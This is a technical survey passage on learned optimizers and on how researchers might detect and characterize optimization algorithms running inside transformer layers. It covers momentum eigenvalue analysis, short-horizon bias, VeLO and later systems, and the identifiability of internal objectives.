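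Training a learned optimizer uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, the optimizer trains a small model, such as an image classifier, for hundreds or thousands of steps. The outer loss is usually the model's average loss over this run, and sometimes its final loss. The outer loop adjusts the optimizer's own weights to reduce the outer loss over many runs.

Learned optimizers are difficult to train because of the gradient of the outer loss. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an optimizer whose only trainable weight is its learning rate η. Starting from w = 1 on the loss ½w², it reaches a loss of ½(1 − η)²⁰⁰ after 100 steps. The derivative of this final loss with respect to η is about 8 × 10⁻⁸ at η = 1.9 and 2 × 10¹⁰ at η = 2.1, just past the stability limit of 2.

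Splitting the run into short windows and computing a gradient within each prevents such explosions, but these gradients leave out every effect beyond the window. When Metz and colleagues trained Adam's learning rate this way from a nearly optimal starting value, short windows moved it in the wrong direction. Many newer systems instead make random changes to the optimizer's weights and compare the resulting losses. One version, persistent evolution strategies, still uses windows but keeps track of the changes made in earlier ones, which removes the bias caused by splitting the run.

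### Point-by-point comparison

| | Learned optimizer | Internal optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Researchers choose the loss, and ordinary code computes its gradient | Researchers must infer it, and the layers must compute any gradient themselves |
| State | Running averages or the hidden vector of a recurrent network, stored separately from the target model | Part of the residual stream, possibly spread over many positions |
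| Steps | As many as the user runs, with the same weights each time | Limited by the number of layers, usually with different weights in each |
| Observable | Every gradient, parameter value and update | Every activation, but without labels for the estimate or the gradient |

A learned optimizer doesn't have to reduce its loss at every step. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, trained a large one on the final loss alone, and the loss could level off or even rise partway through a run. Transformers are likewise often trained only on the last layer's prediction. This was the case for the softmax networks of Lutz and colleagues, where the conditioning sometimes worsened near the end. An intermediate layer that brings no improvement is therefore weak evidence against an internal optimizer.

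Unlike a learned optimizer, a transformer may not be running an optimization algorithm at all. A learned optimizer receives one gradient at a time, so it has to work in steps. A transformer's input contains the whole problem, which allows shortcuts such as using layer normalization to perform division, as Hagiwara found in some small networks. Results about learned optimizers can't show that a transformer optimizes, but they can suggest how to describe its method if it does.

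### Momentum as an eigenvalue

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, took four learned optimizers apart. Each was a recurrent network whose only input was the gradient, so any memory of past gradients had to form inside it. For every parameter x, the network keeps a state vector h and computes

hₖ₊₁ = F(hₖ, gₖ) and xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + u·hₖ₊₁,

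where F is the trained update and u is a trained readout vector.

The researchers trained four optimizers: one on random linear regression problems, one on the Rosenbrock function (a two-variable test problem with a curved valley), and two on small neural networks with 8,577 and 82,250 parameters. The inner runs lasted only around 200 steps, so the researchers could compute the outer gradient over a whole run. All four optimizers achieved a lower average loss than Adam and two other standard methods, even though the researchers had tried 2,500 settings for each standard method. However, averaging over the run favors early progress, and on regression, the standard method momentum was still reducing the loss late in the run.

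Momentum keeps a velocity v, updates it as v ← βv + g, and moves the parameter by −αv. A past gradient therefore continues to influence later steps, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of β each time. To look for this in the trained networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the gradient to zero and searched for a fixed point h\*, a state that F leaves unchanged. Near such a point, F is approximately linear:

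F(h, g) ≈ h\* + J(h − h\*) + cg.

The matrix J holds the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, and the vector c describes how the gradient affects the new state. For each eigenvalue β of J, some combination of the state variables follows the momentum update with that β, apart from a constant.

A state with two variables shows how this works. Suppose the fixed point is zero and the update is

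h₁ ← 0.7h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.5g

h₂ ← 0.2h₁ + 0.4h₂ + 0.5g,

and the parameter changes by −0.1(h₁ + h₂). None of these coefficients is 0.9, and neither variable behaves like a velocity. After a single gradient of 1 followed by zeros, h₁ goes through 0.5, 0.6 and 0.57, so at first it grows. But the matrix with entries 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.2. Adding the two equations gives

h₁ + h₂ ← 0.9(h₁ + h₂) + g.

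The sum is a velocity with β = 0.9 that takes the successive values 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The combination 2h₁ − 5h₂ has eigenvalue 0.2, so it decays quickly, and it does not affect the parameter. The optimizer is therefore exactly momentum with a learning rate of 0.1.

In three of the four trained optimizers, the state converged to a single fixed point, and one or two eigenvalues accounted for most of the behavior. The best evidence comes from a regression optimizer at an earlier stage of training. Its dominant eigenvalue and the corresponding learning rate matched the optimal settings for momentum, which can be derived mathematically. This component, run alone, behaved almost exactly like the full network. With more training, the optimizer outperformed momentum.

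The fourth optimizer, which trained the largest network on images of handwritten digits, had more complicated dynamics. Its state could settle anywhere along a line of fixed points, and several components resembled momentum at different timescales.

### Clipping, schedules and rate adaptation

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also held each optimizer's state fixed and plotted the parameter change against the gradient. For gradient descent, this plot is a straight line whose slope is minus the learning rate. The plots for the learned optimizers were straight in the middle and flattened out for large gradients, which has the effect of gradient clipping, a standard way to prevent oversized steps. The Rosenbrock optimizer used the flat part, while the regression optimizer stayed mostly in the straight part. For the digit classifier, the curve bent back at large gradients, and the researchers could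 not explain why.

Two of the optimizers had also learned a learning-rate schedule. With the gradient held at zero, their state still drifted toward a fixed point. The drift did not move the parameter, because it ran along directions that don't affect the readout. It did change how strongly the update depended on the gradient, so the effective learning rate first rose and then fell.

The researchers repeated the fixed-point search with the gradient held at other constant values. In three optimizers, larger gradients moved the fixed point along an S-shaped curve toward states with a lower learning rate. A run of large gradients therefore reduces the step size, much as in Adam, but through a different mechanism.

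### Repeating the analysis across transformer layers

This analysis assumes that F is the same at every step. In most transformers each layer has its own weights, so there is no single map with fixed points to find. The eigenvalues of separate layers can also be misleading. Suppose one layer turns (p, q) into (2q, 0) and the next turns (p, q) into (0, 2p). Both maps have only zero as an eigenvalue, and applying either one twice would give (0, 0). In sequence they turn (p, q) into (0, 4q), which quadruples q.

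Researchers would therefore need a common set of coordinates across layers. They would have to identify, for instance with probes, the directions of each layer's residual stream that hold the current estimate and the velocity, if there is one. They could then measure how small changes along these directions in one layer affect the estimate and velocity in the next, and how much of the effect spreads to other directions. These derivatives depend on the activations, so researchers would have to measure them on many prompts.

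The gradient creates another difficulty. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could set it to zero because it came from outside, but a transformer computes any gradient from the same activations that hold the estimate. For momentum on a quadratic loss with curvature λ, one full step changes the error e and the velocity v to

v′ = βv + λe and e′ = e − αv′.

The eigenvalues of this combined map multiply to β and sum to 1 + β − αλ. With β = 0.9, α = 0.1 and λ = 2, they are 0.85 ± 0.42i, so 0.9 is no longer an eigenvalue. Prompts with different known curvatures would separate the two effects, because only the sum depends on λ.

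A more direct test would change the supposed velocity without changing the current estimate, then check whether the next layer's estimate changes. This could distinguish between Chebyshev and Richardson iteration, two candidate algorithms for the next-token networks of von Oswald and colleagues, since only Chebyshev uses the previous change in the estimate. A final check would replace the layers with the fitted linear maps and measure how much accuracy the network loses.

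A transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly would be easier to study because it has a single update map. The original method therefore applies, though the problem with the gradient remains.

### Short-horizon bias

An optimizer trained on short runs can perform badly on long ones. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, use a quadratic loss with noisy gradients, like those from random batches of data, to explain why. Lowering the learning rate reduces random movement along steep axes, which improves the loss immediately. It also slows progress along flat axes, but this makes the loss worse only later in training.

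For example, suppose a steep axis has curvature 1 and its noise variance equals the squared starting error. Minimizing the expected loss on this axis one step ahead gives learning rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Over 250 steps, this schedule removes only 5% of the average error along an axis with curvature 0.01, while a constant rate of 1/2 removes 71%.

Wu and colleagues tested a 1,000-dimensional problem in which all axes shared one learning rate and one momentum value at each step. Choosing both values to minimize the next step's loss led to a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps, compared with 42.19 for the best constant values and 4.25 for a schedule optimized over the whole run. In a small image classifier trained for 20,000 steps, tuning the schedule for only the first 100 made the final training loss more than 1,000 times as high as tuning it for all 20,000.

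Short-horizon bias requires both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, choosing the best learning rate and momentum one step at a time is equivalent to conjugate gradient, so the best short-term choices are also the best long-term ones. Internal optimizers normally avoid this noise because every layer works with the same examples, so the gradient does not fluctuate randomly between layers, even if the outputs in the prompt are noisy. The bias is therefore not a reason to expect internal optimizers to take overly small steps.

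Steps that are too large seem a more likely problem. When Wu and colleagues removed the noise by using a single batch to look ahead, the learning rates grew so large that training became unstable. Von Oswald and colleagues' single-layer transformers also took steps that were too large to apply repeatedly, because training had fitted the step size to a single step.

### VeLO

With VeLO, Metz and colleagues tried to use scale to overcome the problems of short runs and narrow training. For each weight matrix in the target model, a recurrent network generates the weights of a tiny second network, which updates every parameter in that matrix. The recurrent network's inputs include the current loss and the fraction of training completed. VeLO was trained on complete runs across a wide range of tasks, which took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU-month is one month of computation on one of Google's AI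 chips). It was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023), an independent evaluation, was much less favorable. It compared VeLO with five standard optimizers at their default settings on four larger tasks, and VeLO had the lowest final training loss on only one. VeLO's results also depended on the planned number of training steps, a setting that its creators had not counted as something to tune. When the researchers set this to the number of steps that would fit into the full time limit, VeLO reached the target training loss on a molecular-graph task but not on an advertising dataset. When they set it to 75% of that number, the results were reversed.

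### Longer runs at lower cost

Three systems from 2026 took far less compute to train than VeLO and still worked on long training runs. The table lists each system's longest test and main weaknesses. AdamW is a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. ImageNet is a large image-classification dataset.

| Optimizer | Inner runs in training | Longest test | Result in that test | Main weakness |
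|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celo2 | 100 to 2,000 steps | 50,000 steps on ImageNet | better than tuned AdamW and VeLO | needs a hand-tuned step size |
| Celo2 trained with ELO | up to 2,000 steps, often resumed | 50,000 steps on ImageNet | 76.4% accuracy, AdamW 74.0% | worse than Muon on a large language model |
| Gradient-history optimizer | 160 steps | 100,000 steps on BERT-Tiny | loss 3.46, untuned Adam 3.81 | worse than Adam when it updates all parameters |

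In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained their optimizer in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. The outer loop updated Celo2 after every 50 steps of inner training runs that lasted up to 2,000 steps. The ImageNet test was 25 times longer than the longest of these runs, and Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps as VeLO. Celo2 also beat AdamW on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the models it was trained on. VeLO failed on models with more than about 600 million parameters.

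Celo2 learns only the direction of the update. Its code rescales every update to a standard size, and the user sets the learning rate and its schedule. Without this step, the validation loss of a small language model rose from 3.81 to 3.96. Training variety mattered more, as the loss rose to 4.42 when Moudgil and colleagues stopped randomly rescaling the target model's parameters during training.

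Much of Celo2 is also hand-designed. It uses a version of Newton–Schulz iteration to bring the singular values of weight-matrix updates close to 1, and it leaves some other parameters to AdamW. Muon, a hand-designed optimizer, applies the same adjustment to momentum. On a 124-million-parameter language model, Muon had a final loss of 3.3564, compared with 3.3679 for standard Celo2 and 3.3559 for a variant with Muon's update size. The learned part therefore offers little improvement over the best hand-designed method on this task.

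Huang and colleagues changed the training procedure instead. Inner runs normally start from a newly initialized model, so the optimizer is trained much more on early steps than on late ones. Their method, ELO, saves the model from the point in a run where its loss is lowest and often starts the next run from there. This alone made training unstable, because the untrained optimizer's errors accumulated over long runs. ELO therefore first trains the optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one, then gradually shifts to training it on the target model's loss.

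ELO helped a simpler learned optimizer most, raising its ImageNet accuracy with a vision transformer from 32% to 75%, while Celo2 improved from 75.9% to 76.4%. With ELO, Celo2 also beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but not on one with 1.3 billion. The 50,000-step test may not be longer than the runs used in ELO's training, because repeated restarts can extend those runs. At the highest restart probability Huang and colleagues tried, slightly above the one they chose, some runs continued past step 90,000.

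The gradient-history optimizer has the largest gap in run length between training and testing. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) describe it in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*. The optimizer stores averages of past gradients over separate time spans. A small attention network gives each average a nonnegative weight, and the weighted sum determines the update. They trained it on 160-step runs, computing outer gradients over 20 steps at a time, then used it for 100,000 steps on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model.

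In the best BERT-Tiny result, however, Adam updated the word embeddings and the output layer, which hold roughly nine tenths of the model's parameters. Swapping the two optimizers' roles gave nearly the same loss, 3.48. When the learned optimizer updated everything, the loss was 3.89, compared with 3.82 when Adam did. Choi and colleagues used default settings for Adam, so tuning might reduce its disadvantage. The learned optimizer needed 301 megabytes to store its state, while Adam needed 35.

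Both Celo2 and the gradient-history optimizer limit the size of their updates by design, so their success on long runs doesn't show that an unrestricted learned rule would remain stable. An internal optimizer's updates can also have a useful direction but the wrong scale, as happened when von Oswald and colleagues applied their layer repeatedly. Tests on unfamiliar prompts should therefore measure errors in direction and scale separately. Moudgil and colleagues could try seven learning rates for Celo2 on each new task, but an internal optimizer has to use a step size fixed in training or compute one from the prompt.

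## Working out which objective is being minimized

Nobody chooses an internal objective, so researchers have to infer it from the network's predictions, activations or weights. In regression, squared error on the prompt's examples is the obvious guess, but other objectives often lead to the same predictions.

### Three candidate objectives

The simplest candidate is the squared error itself, Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)². If a noise-free prompt has fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors make this error zero, and gradient descent from w = 0 converges to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.

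The second candidate adds a penalty on large weights, μ|w|². Its minimizer is the ridge regression solution.

The third objective is the expected error of the prediction under a prior, which is a probability distribution over the tasks that might have produced the prompt. The best prediction for a query x is the average of w·x over all tasks, weighted by each task's probability given the examples in the prompt.

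If each coordinate of w has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ², and the outputs contain noise of variance σ², this average equals the ridge prediction with μ = σ²/τ². As the noise shrinks to zero, so does the penalty, and the ridge solution approaches the smallest weight vector that fits the examples. All three objectives therefore give the same predictions on noise-free prompts with Gaussian weights, the task Garg and colleagues used. Researchers need noisy outputs or a different prior to tell the objectives apart.

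A one-dimensional example shows the differences. Every input is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. The ridge column uses μ = 0.25, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1. The last column uses a prior with only two equally likely tasks, w = 1 and w = −1.

| Prompt | Squared error | With penalty | Two-task prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 example, output 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 20 examples, average output 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
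| 20 examples, average output 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Short noisy prompts separate the first two objectives, since the examples in a long prompt outweigh the penalty. Long prompts are better for detecting the two-task prior, if they come from a task outside that prior. For example, an average output of 0.5 over 20 examples is best fit by w = 0.5, but the prior excludes that value, so more examples only push the estimate closer to 1.

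### Fitted weights at different noise levels and depths

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared trained transformers with standard regression methods in two ways. One was the average squared difference between the predictions. The other used induced weights. If the rows of Q are many queries for one context, and ŷ holds the network's predictions on them, the induced weights are

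w̃ = (QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀŷ.

They then measured the squared distance between w̃ and the weights that each standard method finds.

If the network's predictions are linear in the query, the induced weights w̃ summarize everything it does with one context in d numbers. Otherwise, w̃ is only the closest linear model, and it changes with the choice of queries. Fu and colleagues compared weight vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores their length and can therefore miss a ridge penalty. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the penalty only shortens the least-squares solution, so the cosine similarity between the ridge and least-squares solutions is 1 for any penalty, although the squared distance between them can detect the difference.

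Akyürek and colleagues first trained on noise-free problems in eight dimensions. Their best network had 16 layers and agreed closely with least squares by both measures at almost every prompt length. Nearest-neighbor averaging, a single gradient step and one pass of stochastic gradient descent all matched the network less closely. With fewer than eight examples, the network's predictions matched those of the smallest weight vector that fits the examples, as all three objectives imply.

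A further experiment varied the noise σ² and the variance τ² of the hidden weights. It compared the networks with ridge regression at several penalties, using prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, where the penalty matters most. In every case, the best-fitting penalty was σ²/τ². This is good evidence against plain squared error, because the penalty changed with the training distribution exactly as the expected-error objective predicts. The result cannot distinguish a penalty from a Gaussian prior, since the two are mathematically equivalent.

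*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports a result that distinguishes minimizing expected error from minimizing the ridge regression objective. When the hidden weights came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, networks trained on enough different tasks again matched the estimator with the lowest expected error for that distribution. No ridge penalty produces this estimator, so expected error describes the networks' behavior more generally than the ridge objective does.

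Akyürek and colleagues found that the algorithm a network most resembled on noise-free data depended on its depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, although the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. The best predictor for noise-free data uses no penalty, so the shallower networks' resemblance to ridge regression probably results from their limited computation.

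Probing did not further distinguish the objectives. In a four-dimensional problem, Akyürek and colleagues decoded the vector Xᵀy from the activations at around layer 7 and the least-squares weights at around layer 12. All three objectives depend on the outputs through Xᵀy, so a network minimizing any of them could compute it.

### Memorized tasks or a general rule

Akyürek and colleagues gave every training prompt new hidden weights. Raventós and colleagues instead drew a fixed list of M weight vectors before training, usually from a Gaussian, and used only those. There are then two natural priors, one over the M training tasks and one over the Gaussian they came from. The second leads to ridge regression. The first leads to the estimate

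ŵ = Σₘ aₘw⁽ᵐ⁾, with aₘ proportional to exp(−Eₘ/2σ²),

where w⁽ᵐ⁾ is the m-th training task and Eₘ is its total squared error on the examples so far. No other estimator has a lower expected training loss, so a network that minimized its base objective perfectly would use it.

The main network had eight layers, and each prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples in eight dimensions. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network closely followed the memorizing estimator. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression, even though memorizing would still have given a lower training loss.

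To see where this shift would lead, the researchers trained on more prompts per task while keeping the tasks fixed. Below about 16,000 tasks, extra training made the network's predictions more like those of the memorizing estimator. Above about 33,000, it made them more like those of ridge regression. The threshold between these two outcomes roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on the network's own weights during training, lowered the threshold.

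Another test used tasks that lie between two training tasks. At the midpoint, the network did as badly as the memorizing estimator when trained on 32 tasks, and as well as ridge regression when trained on 32,768. Imprecise memorization of the training tasks doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the memorizing estimator with a Gaussian centered on it and chose the width that worked best on new tasks, but the network still did better.

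The threshold depends heavily on the architecture. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), linear attention changes from memorizing to generalizing when the number of training tasks is about equal to the dimension, whatever the test tasks are. For eight dimensions, the threshold would be about eight tasks instead of more than 16,000. A likely reason is that a linear attention layer cannot compute the exponential weights that the memorizing estimator requires.

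The internal objective can also change during training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, model the network's prediction as a weighted average of the memorizing prediction and the general one. The log odds in favor of memorizing are

γN¹⁻ᵅΔL − ΔK,

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is, and ΔK measures how much more complex it is. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the simpler general rule wins. Later, the loss term can overtake it. Having more tasks makes memorizing more complex and brings the two predictors' losses closer together, so the switch takes longer.

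Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data. The only constants they fitted were γ, α and a third inside ΔK. For linear regression, the model explained an average of 97% of the variance in transformers' predictions across many combinations of task count and training time. They tested it on prompts from the training tasks, so it may describe predictions on new tasks less well.

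A weighted average of two predictions also minimizes an objective, the sum of the two expected errors with the same weights. A network halfway through the switch therefore doesn't correspond to any one of the three candidates. It isn't quite equivalent to a single broader prior either, because under such a prior the weights would depend on how well each kind of task fits the prompt, while here training alone sets them.

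Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only move closer to the general rule. Their networks learned a simpler task, estimating the proportions of colored balls in an urn, and drifted slowly toward memorizing even when there were many training urns. Raventós and colleagues had trained smaller networks for two million steps and found no such drift above the threshold, but Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicts that the training time needed for the drift grows faster than the number of tasks. If so, the threshold partly reflects how long the researchers trained their networks.

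Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated how much data it takes to learn each rule in a nearly identical setting, where each document consists of words drawn at random from one of D topics. The amount doesn't depend on D for the general rule, but memorizing requires more training words than there are numbers to learn (D times the vocabulary size). One-layer transformers followed both predictions, first learning the general rule and then losing it. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which the test loss rises during training if there are few tasks and falls steadily if there are many.

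If the same count applied to regression, a lack of data would not explain the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. Memorizing 32,768 tasks in eight dimensions means learning about 262,000 numbers, and their standard training run used about two billion examples. Limited capacity or the path of training seems more likely to explain the threshold.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found evidence of both memorization and a general rule in two-layer transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorized. Above that number, they first learned a general rule that counts which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The paper estimates that the networks would eventually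 switch to memorizing with up to about 7,000 chains, but never with more.

The lower threshold depends on which mechanism forms first. Slowing the growth of the general mechanism roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorization by supplying the chain's identity raised it tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store. This upper threshold is less certain because the researchers extrapolated it from the growing delay before memorization began.

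Gibson and colleagues also found that a memorizing network averages information over the whole sequence into a vector that identifies the chain. Later layers use this vector to retrieve the chain's transition probabilities. When they replaced the vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to the other chain. This computation approximately minimizes expected error over the training chains, but the network recognizes the chain and retrieves its probabilities, with no sign of repeated steps toward a minimum. Matching an objective's minimizer is therefore not enough to show that a network contains an internal optimizer.

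### The training set that the network builds

An objective also depends on its data, and a transformer trained to predict the next vector has to assemble its own input-output pairs. Von Oswald and colleagues found that in the first layer of a seven-layer softmax transformer trained this way, each position attended almost entirely to itself and the position before it. This joins each vector to its predecessor, a step called token binding, and later layers can use the resulting pairs as training examples.

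The training task determines what the network binds. When the researchers hid part of the system's state, a single vector did not contain enough information to predict the next one. The networks then stored about four previous vectors at each position, which gave the internal model a longer input. For sequences with nonlinear dynamics, the early feed-forward layers transformed the vectors before the binding step, so the internal objective was a linear regression on the transformed vectors.

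The researchers then gave the trained networks a new kind of prompt, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, in which each output is yᵢ = Wxᵢ for a hidden matrix W. A user would expect the network to fit the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). But the network binds every consecutive pair, including each output with the unrelated input that follows it. In effect, its objective is

Σᵢ |yᵢ − Φxᵢ|² + Σᵢ |xᵢ₊₁ − Φyᵢ|².

Only the first sum belongs to the user's task. In these tests W was a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths, and the inputs were standard normal, so the xᵢ and yᵢ have the same distribution. Half the pairs in a long prompt are best fit by Φ = W. In the other half, the target is unrelated to the input, so the best linear prediction is zero. The minimizer over all the pairs therefore approaches W/2 as the prompt grows. Every prediction is then half the correct size, and the squared error levels off at a quarter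 of what always predicting zero would give.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that the networks learned from these prompts, but less well than proper regression would. The error rose briefly before it fell, a pattern called early ascent that also occurs in language models. Ordinary least squares on the same overlapping pairs had a similar error curve, including the early rise, so the rise comes from the objective and not from a failure to minimize it.

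A rough calculation shows why the error rises at first. At the start of a prompt in d dimensions, each correct pair removes about 1/d of the error and each false pair adds about as much, so overlaps between the inputs make the net change an increase. If the false pairs behave like independent noise, unpenalized least squares in 20 dimensions has an error of about 1.4 after five examples, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1. The error peaks at around ten examples, when there are about as many pairs as dimensions, and falls to about 0.44 after 50; adding a penalty lowers the peak.

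Inserting a trained separator token between examples improved the predictions considerably, which also points to the false pairs as the cause. The network optimized well throughout, but on a different dataset from the one the user intended.

### Many objectives fit the same steps

Even if researchers could observe every step an internal optimizer takes, they could not always tell which objective it reduces. This follows from a short derivation. Take a quadratic loss with its minimum at w\* and curvature matrix H:

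L(w) = ½(w − w\*)ᵀH(w − w\*).

Its gradient is H(w − w\*). A preconditioned step, with the step size included in the preconditioner P, changes the error e = w − w\* to

e′ = (I − PH)e.

The matrices P and H appear only as the product A = PH, so any other pair with the same product gives the same steps from every starting point.

Suppose A is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 0.1. The loss could have curvatures 1 and 0.01, with preconditioner entries 0.5 and 10. It could also have curvatures 0.01 and 1, with preconditioner entries 50 and 0.1. The first loss is 100 times as sensitive to errors along the first axis as to errors along the second, and the second loss reverses this, but the two optimizers take identical steps.

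If A has distinct positive eigenvalues, we can write the error as a combination of the eigenvectors of A, with coefficients z₁, …, zd. Every loss that fits the steps then has the form ½ Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ², where the cᵢ can be any positive numbers. The steps therefore determine the axes and the location of the minimum, but not the relative weights of the axes.

Comparing prompts can remove this freedom if the preconditioner P is the same for all of them. With Aⱼ = PHⱼ on prompt j, each P⁻¹Aⱼ must be symmetric because it equals the Hessian Hⱼ. If the curvature varies enough between prompts, only one P, up to scale, makes all of these matrices symmetric. Researchers could then compute each Hⱼ and check whether it matches the Gram matrix of the examples, as it should for squared error.

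The single linear layers that Ahn and colleagues analyzed meet this condition because their preconditioner is part of the trained weights, but deeper networks generally don't. In GD++, earlier layers transform the data using the prompt's curvature, so the effective preconditioner changes from prompt to prompt and the objective is ambiguous again.

### Stopping early has the same effect as a penalty

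A network with few layers may stop well before it reaches w\*. Its final estimate then reflects both the objective and the stopping point. For gradient descent from zero, the estimate along an axis with curvature λ reaches the fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of the least-squares value after k steps. A penalty r on that axis gives the fraction λ/(λ + r). The two are equal when

r = λq/(1 − q), where q = (1 − ηλ)ᵏ.

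If q is between 0 and 1, stopping early when minimizing plain squared error therefore gives exactly the same estimate as fully minimizing an objective with a penalty that varies by axis. The table compares ten steps at η = 0.1 with ridge regression using a penalty of 1 on every axis.

| Curvature | Fraction after 10 steps | Fraction with ridge penalty 1 | Penalty that matches 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
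| 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.005 |

Stopping after k steps gives almost the same estimate as ridge regression with penalty 1/(ηk) along flat axes, but an estimate much closer to least squares along steep ones. Researchers could look for this difference by measuring how strongly a network shrinks its induced weights along axes of known curvature.

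Another test is to add layers, which should remove shrinkage caused by stopping early but not by a penalty. By this test, the results of Akyürek and colleagues suggest that both occur. The resemblance to ridge regression disappeared in deeper networks on noise-free data, but large networks still matched ridge regression with the optimal penalty on noisy data.

### A test based on eigenvalues

Many pairs of P and H give the same product A = PH, but not every matrix A can be factored this way. If P and H must both be symmetric and positive definite (all eigenvalues positive), the factorization exists exactly when A is diagonalizable and its eigenvalues are all real and positive.

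One direction of the proof uses the square root of P, the symmetric positive definite matrix whose square is P:

PH = P^½ (P^½ H P^½) P^−½.

The matrix in parentheses is symmetric and positive definite, so it is diagonalizable with positive real eigenvalues. PH represents the same linear map in different coordinates, so it is also diagonalizable and has the same eigenvalues.

For the other direction, let the columns of V be the eigenvectors of A, and let Λ be the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues, so that A = VΛV⁻¹. Then P = VΛVᵀ and H = (VVᵀ)⁻¹ are both symmetric and positive definite, and PH = A.

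This gives a test for a trained network. The version here is a derivation, not an experimental result. Researchers would first fix the inputs of a noise-free prompt, with at least as many examples as dimensions, and create several versions with different hidden weights w. They would then use readouts to find the induced weights before and after one layer. If the columns of E and E′ hold the errors before and after the layer for d versions of the prompt, then

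A = I − E′E⁻¹.

Running more versions of the prompt would show whether the layer's update is linear. The formula assumes that the minimizer is w itself, so it would not apply directly to a network that minimizes a penalized objective.

A complex eigenvalue would rule out plain preconditioned descent on any quadratic loss in that layer. For example, take

A = [0.5, −0.3; 0.3, 0.5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 0.3i, and the estimate spirals in toward w\*. The squared distance to w\* still falls by 66% at every step. A loss that falls from layer to layer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because a network can reduce a loss steadily without taking preconditioned gradient steps on it.

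Complex eigenvalues are consistent with momentum, because the combined update of the estimate and the velocity can have them even on a quadratic loss. They can therefore appear in A if researchers measure it by changing activations that hold both quantities. Measuring only the estimate can miss the velocity, because momentum that starts from rest with a fixed preconditioner gives only real eigenvalues in the formula above, though some may be negative.

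Measurement error can also produce complex eigenvalues. If two eigenvalues are both 0.5, errors of 0.01 and −0.01 in the off-diagonal entries turn them into 0.5 ± 0.01i. This is especially likely with prompts whose inputs vary equally in all directions, so it would be better to repeat the measurement on prompts with well-separated curvatures.

Failing the test can rule out an explanation, but passing it is only weak evidence for one. Newton–Schulz iteration and GD++ with suitable step sizes both pass, because their errors shrink by a real factor along each eigenvector of the Gram matrix. A network that computed the least-squares solution in a single layer by some other method would also pass.

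### The parallel with inferring preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a more general result about people and other agents in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model behavior as produced by a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. Any behavior is compatible with many such pairs. For example, an agent that perfectly maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimizes the negative of that reward. Choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem, because some badly wrong pairs are about as simple as the right one. Inferring the reward therefore requires assumptions that can't be derived from the behavior.

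In the quadratic case, the preconditioner P corresponds to the planner and the curvature to the reward. Changing the sign of both leaves their product unchanged, as in the example of the two agents. Requiring P to be positive definite rules out this sign change, and is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind.

The remaining ambiguity is milder than theirs. Every allowed pair of objective and preconditioner has the same minimizer, so a network that converges gives the same answer whichever pair is correct. The choice matters when something keeps the network from reaching the minimum. In the example with curvatures 1 and 0.01, an error of 0.1 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second gives a loss of about 0.006, while swapping the two errors gives 0.125. Reversing the curvatures reverses this ranking, and researchers cannot determine from the steps alone which ranking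 applies to the network. Unlike someone who can only observe behavior, however, they can look in the weights for a preconditioner that stays the same across prompts.

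## Where internal optimizers generalize and where they fail

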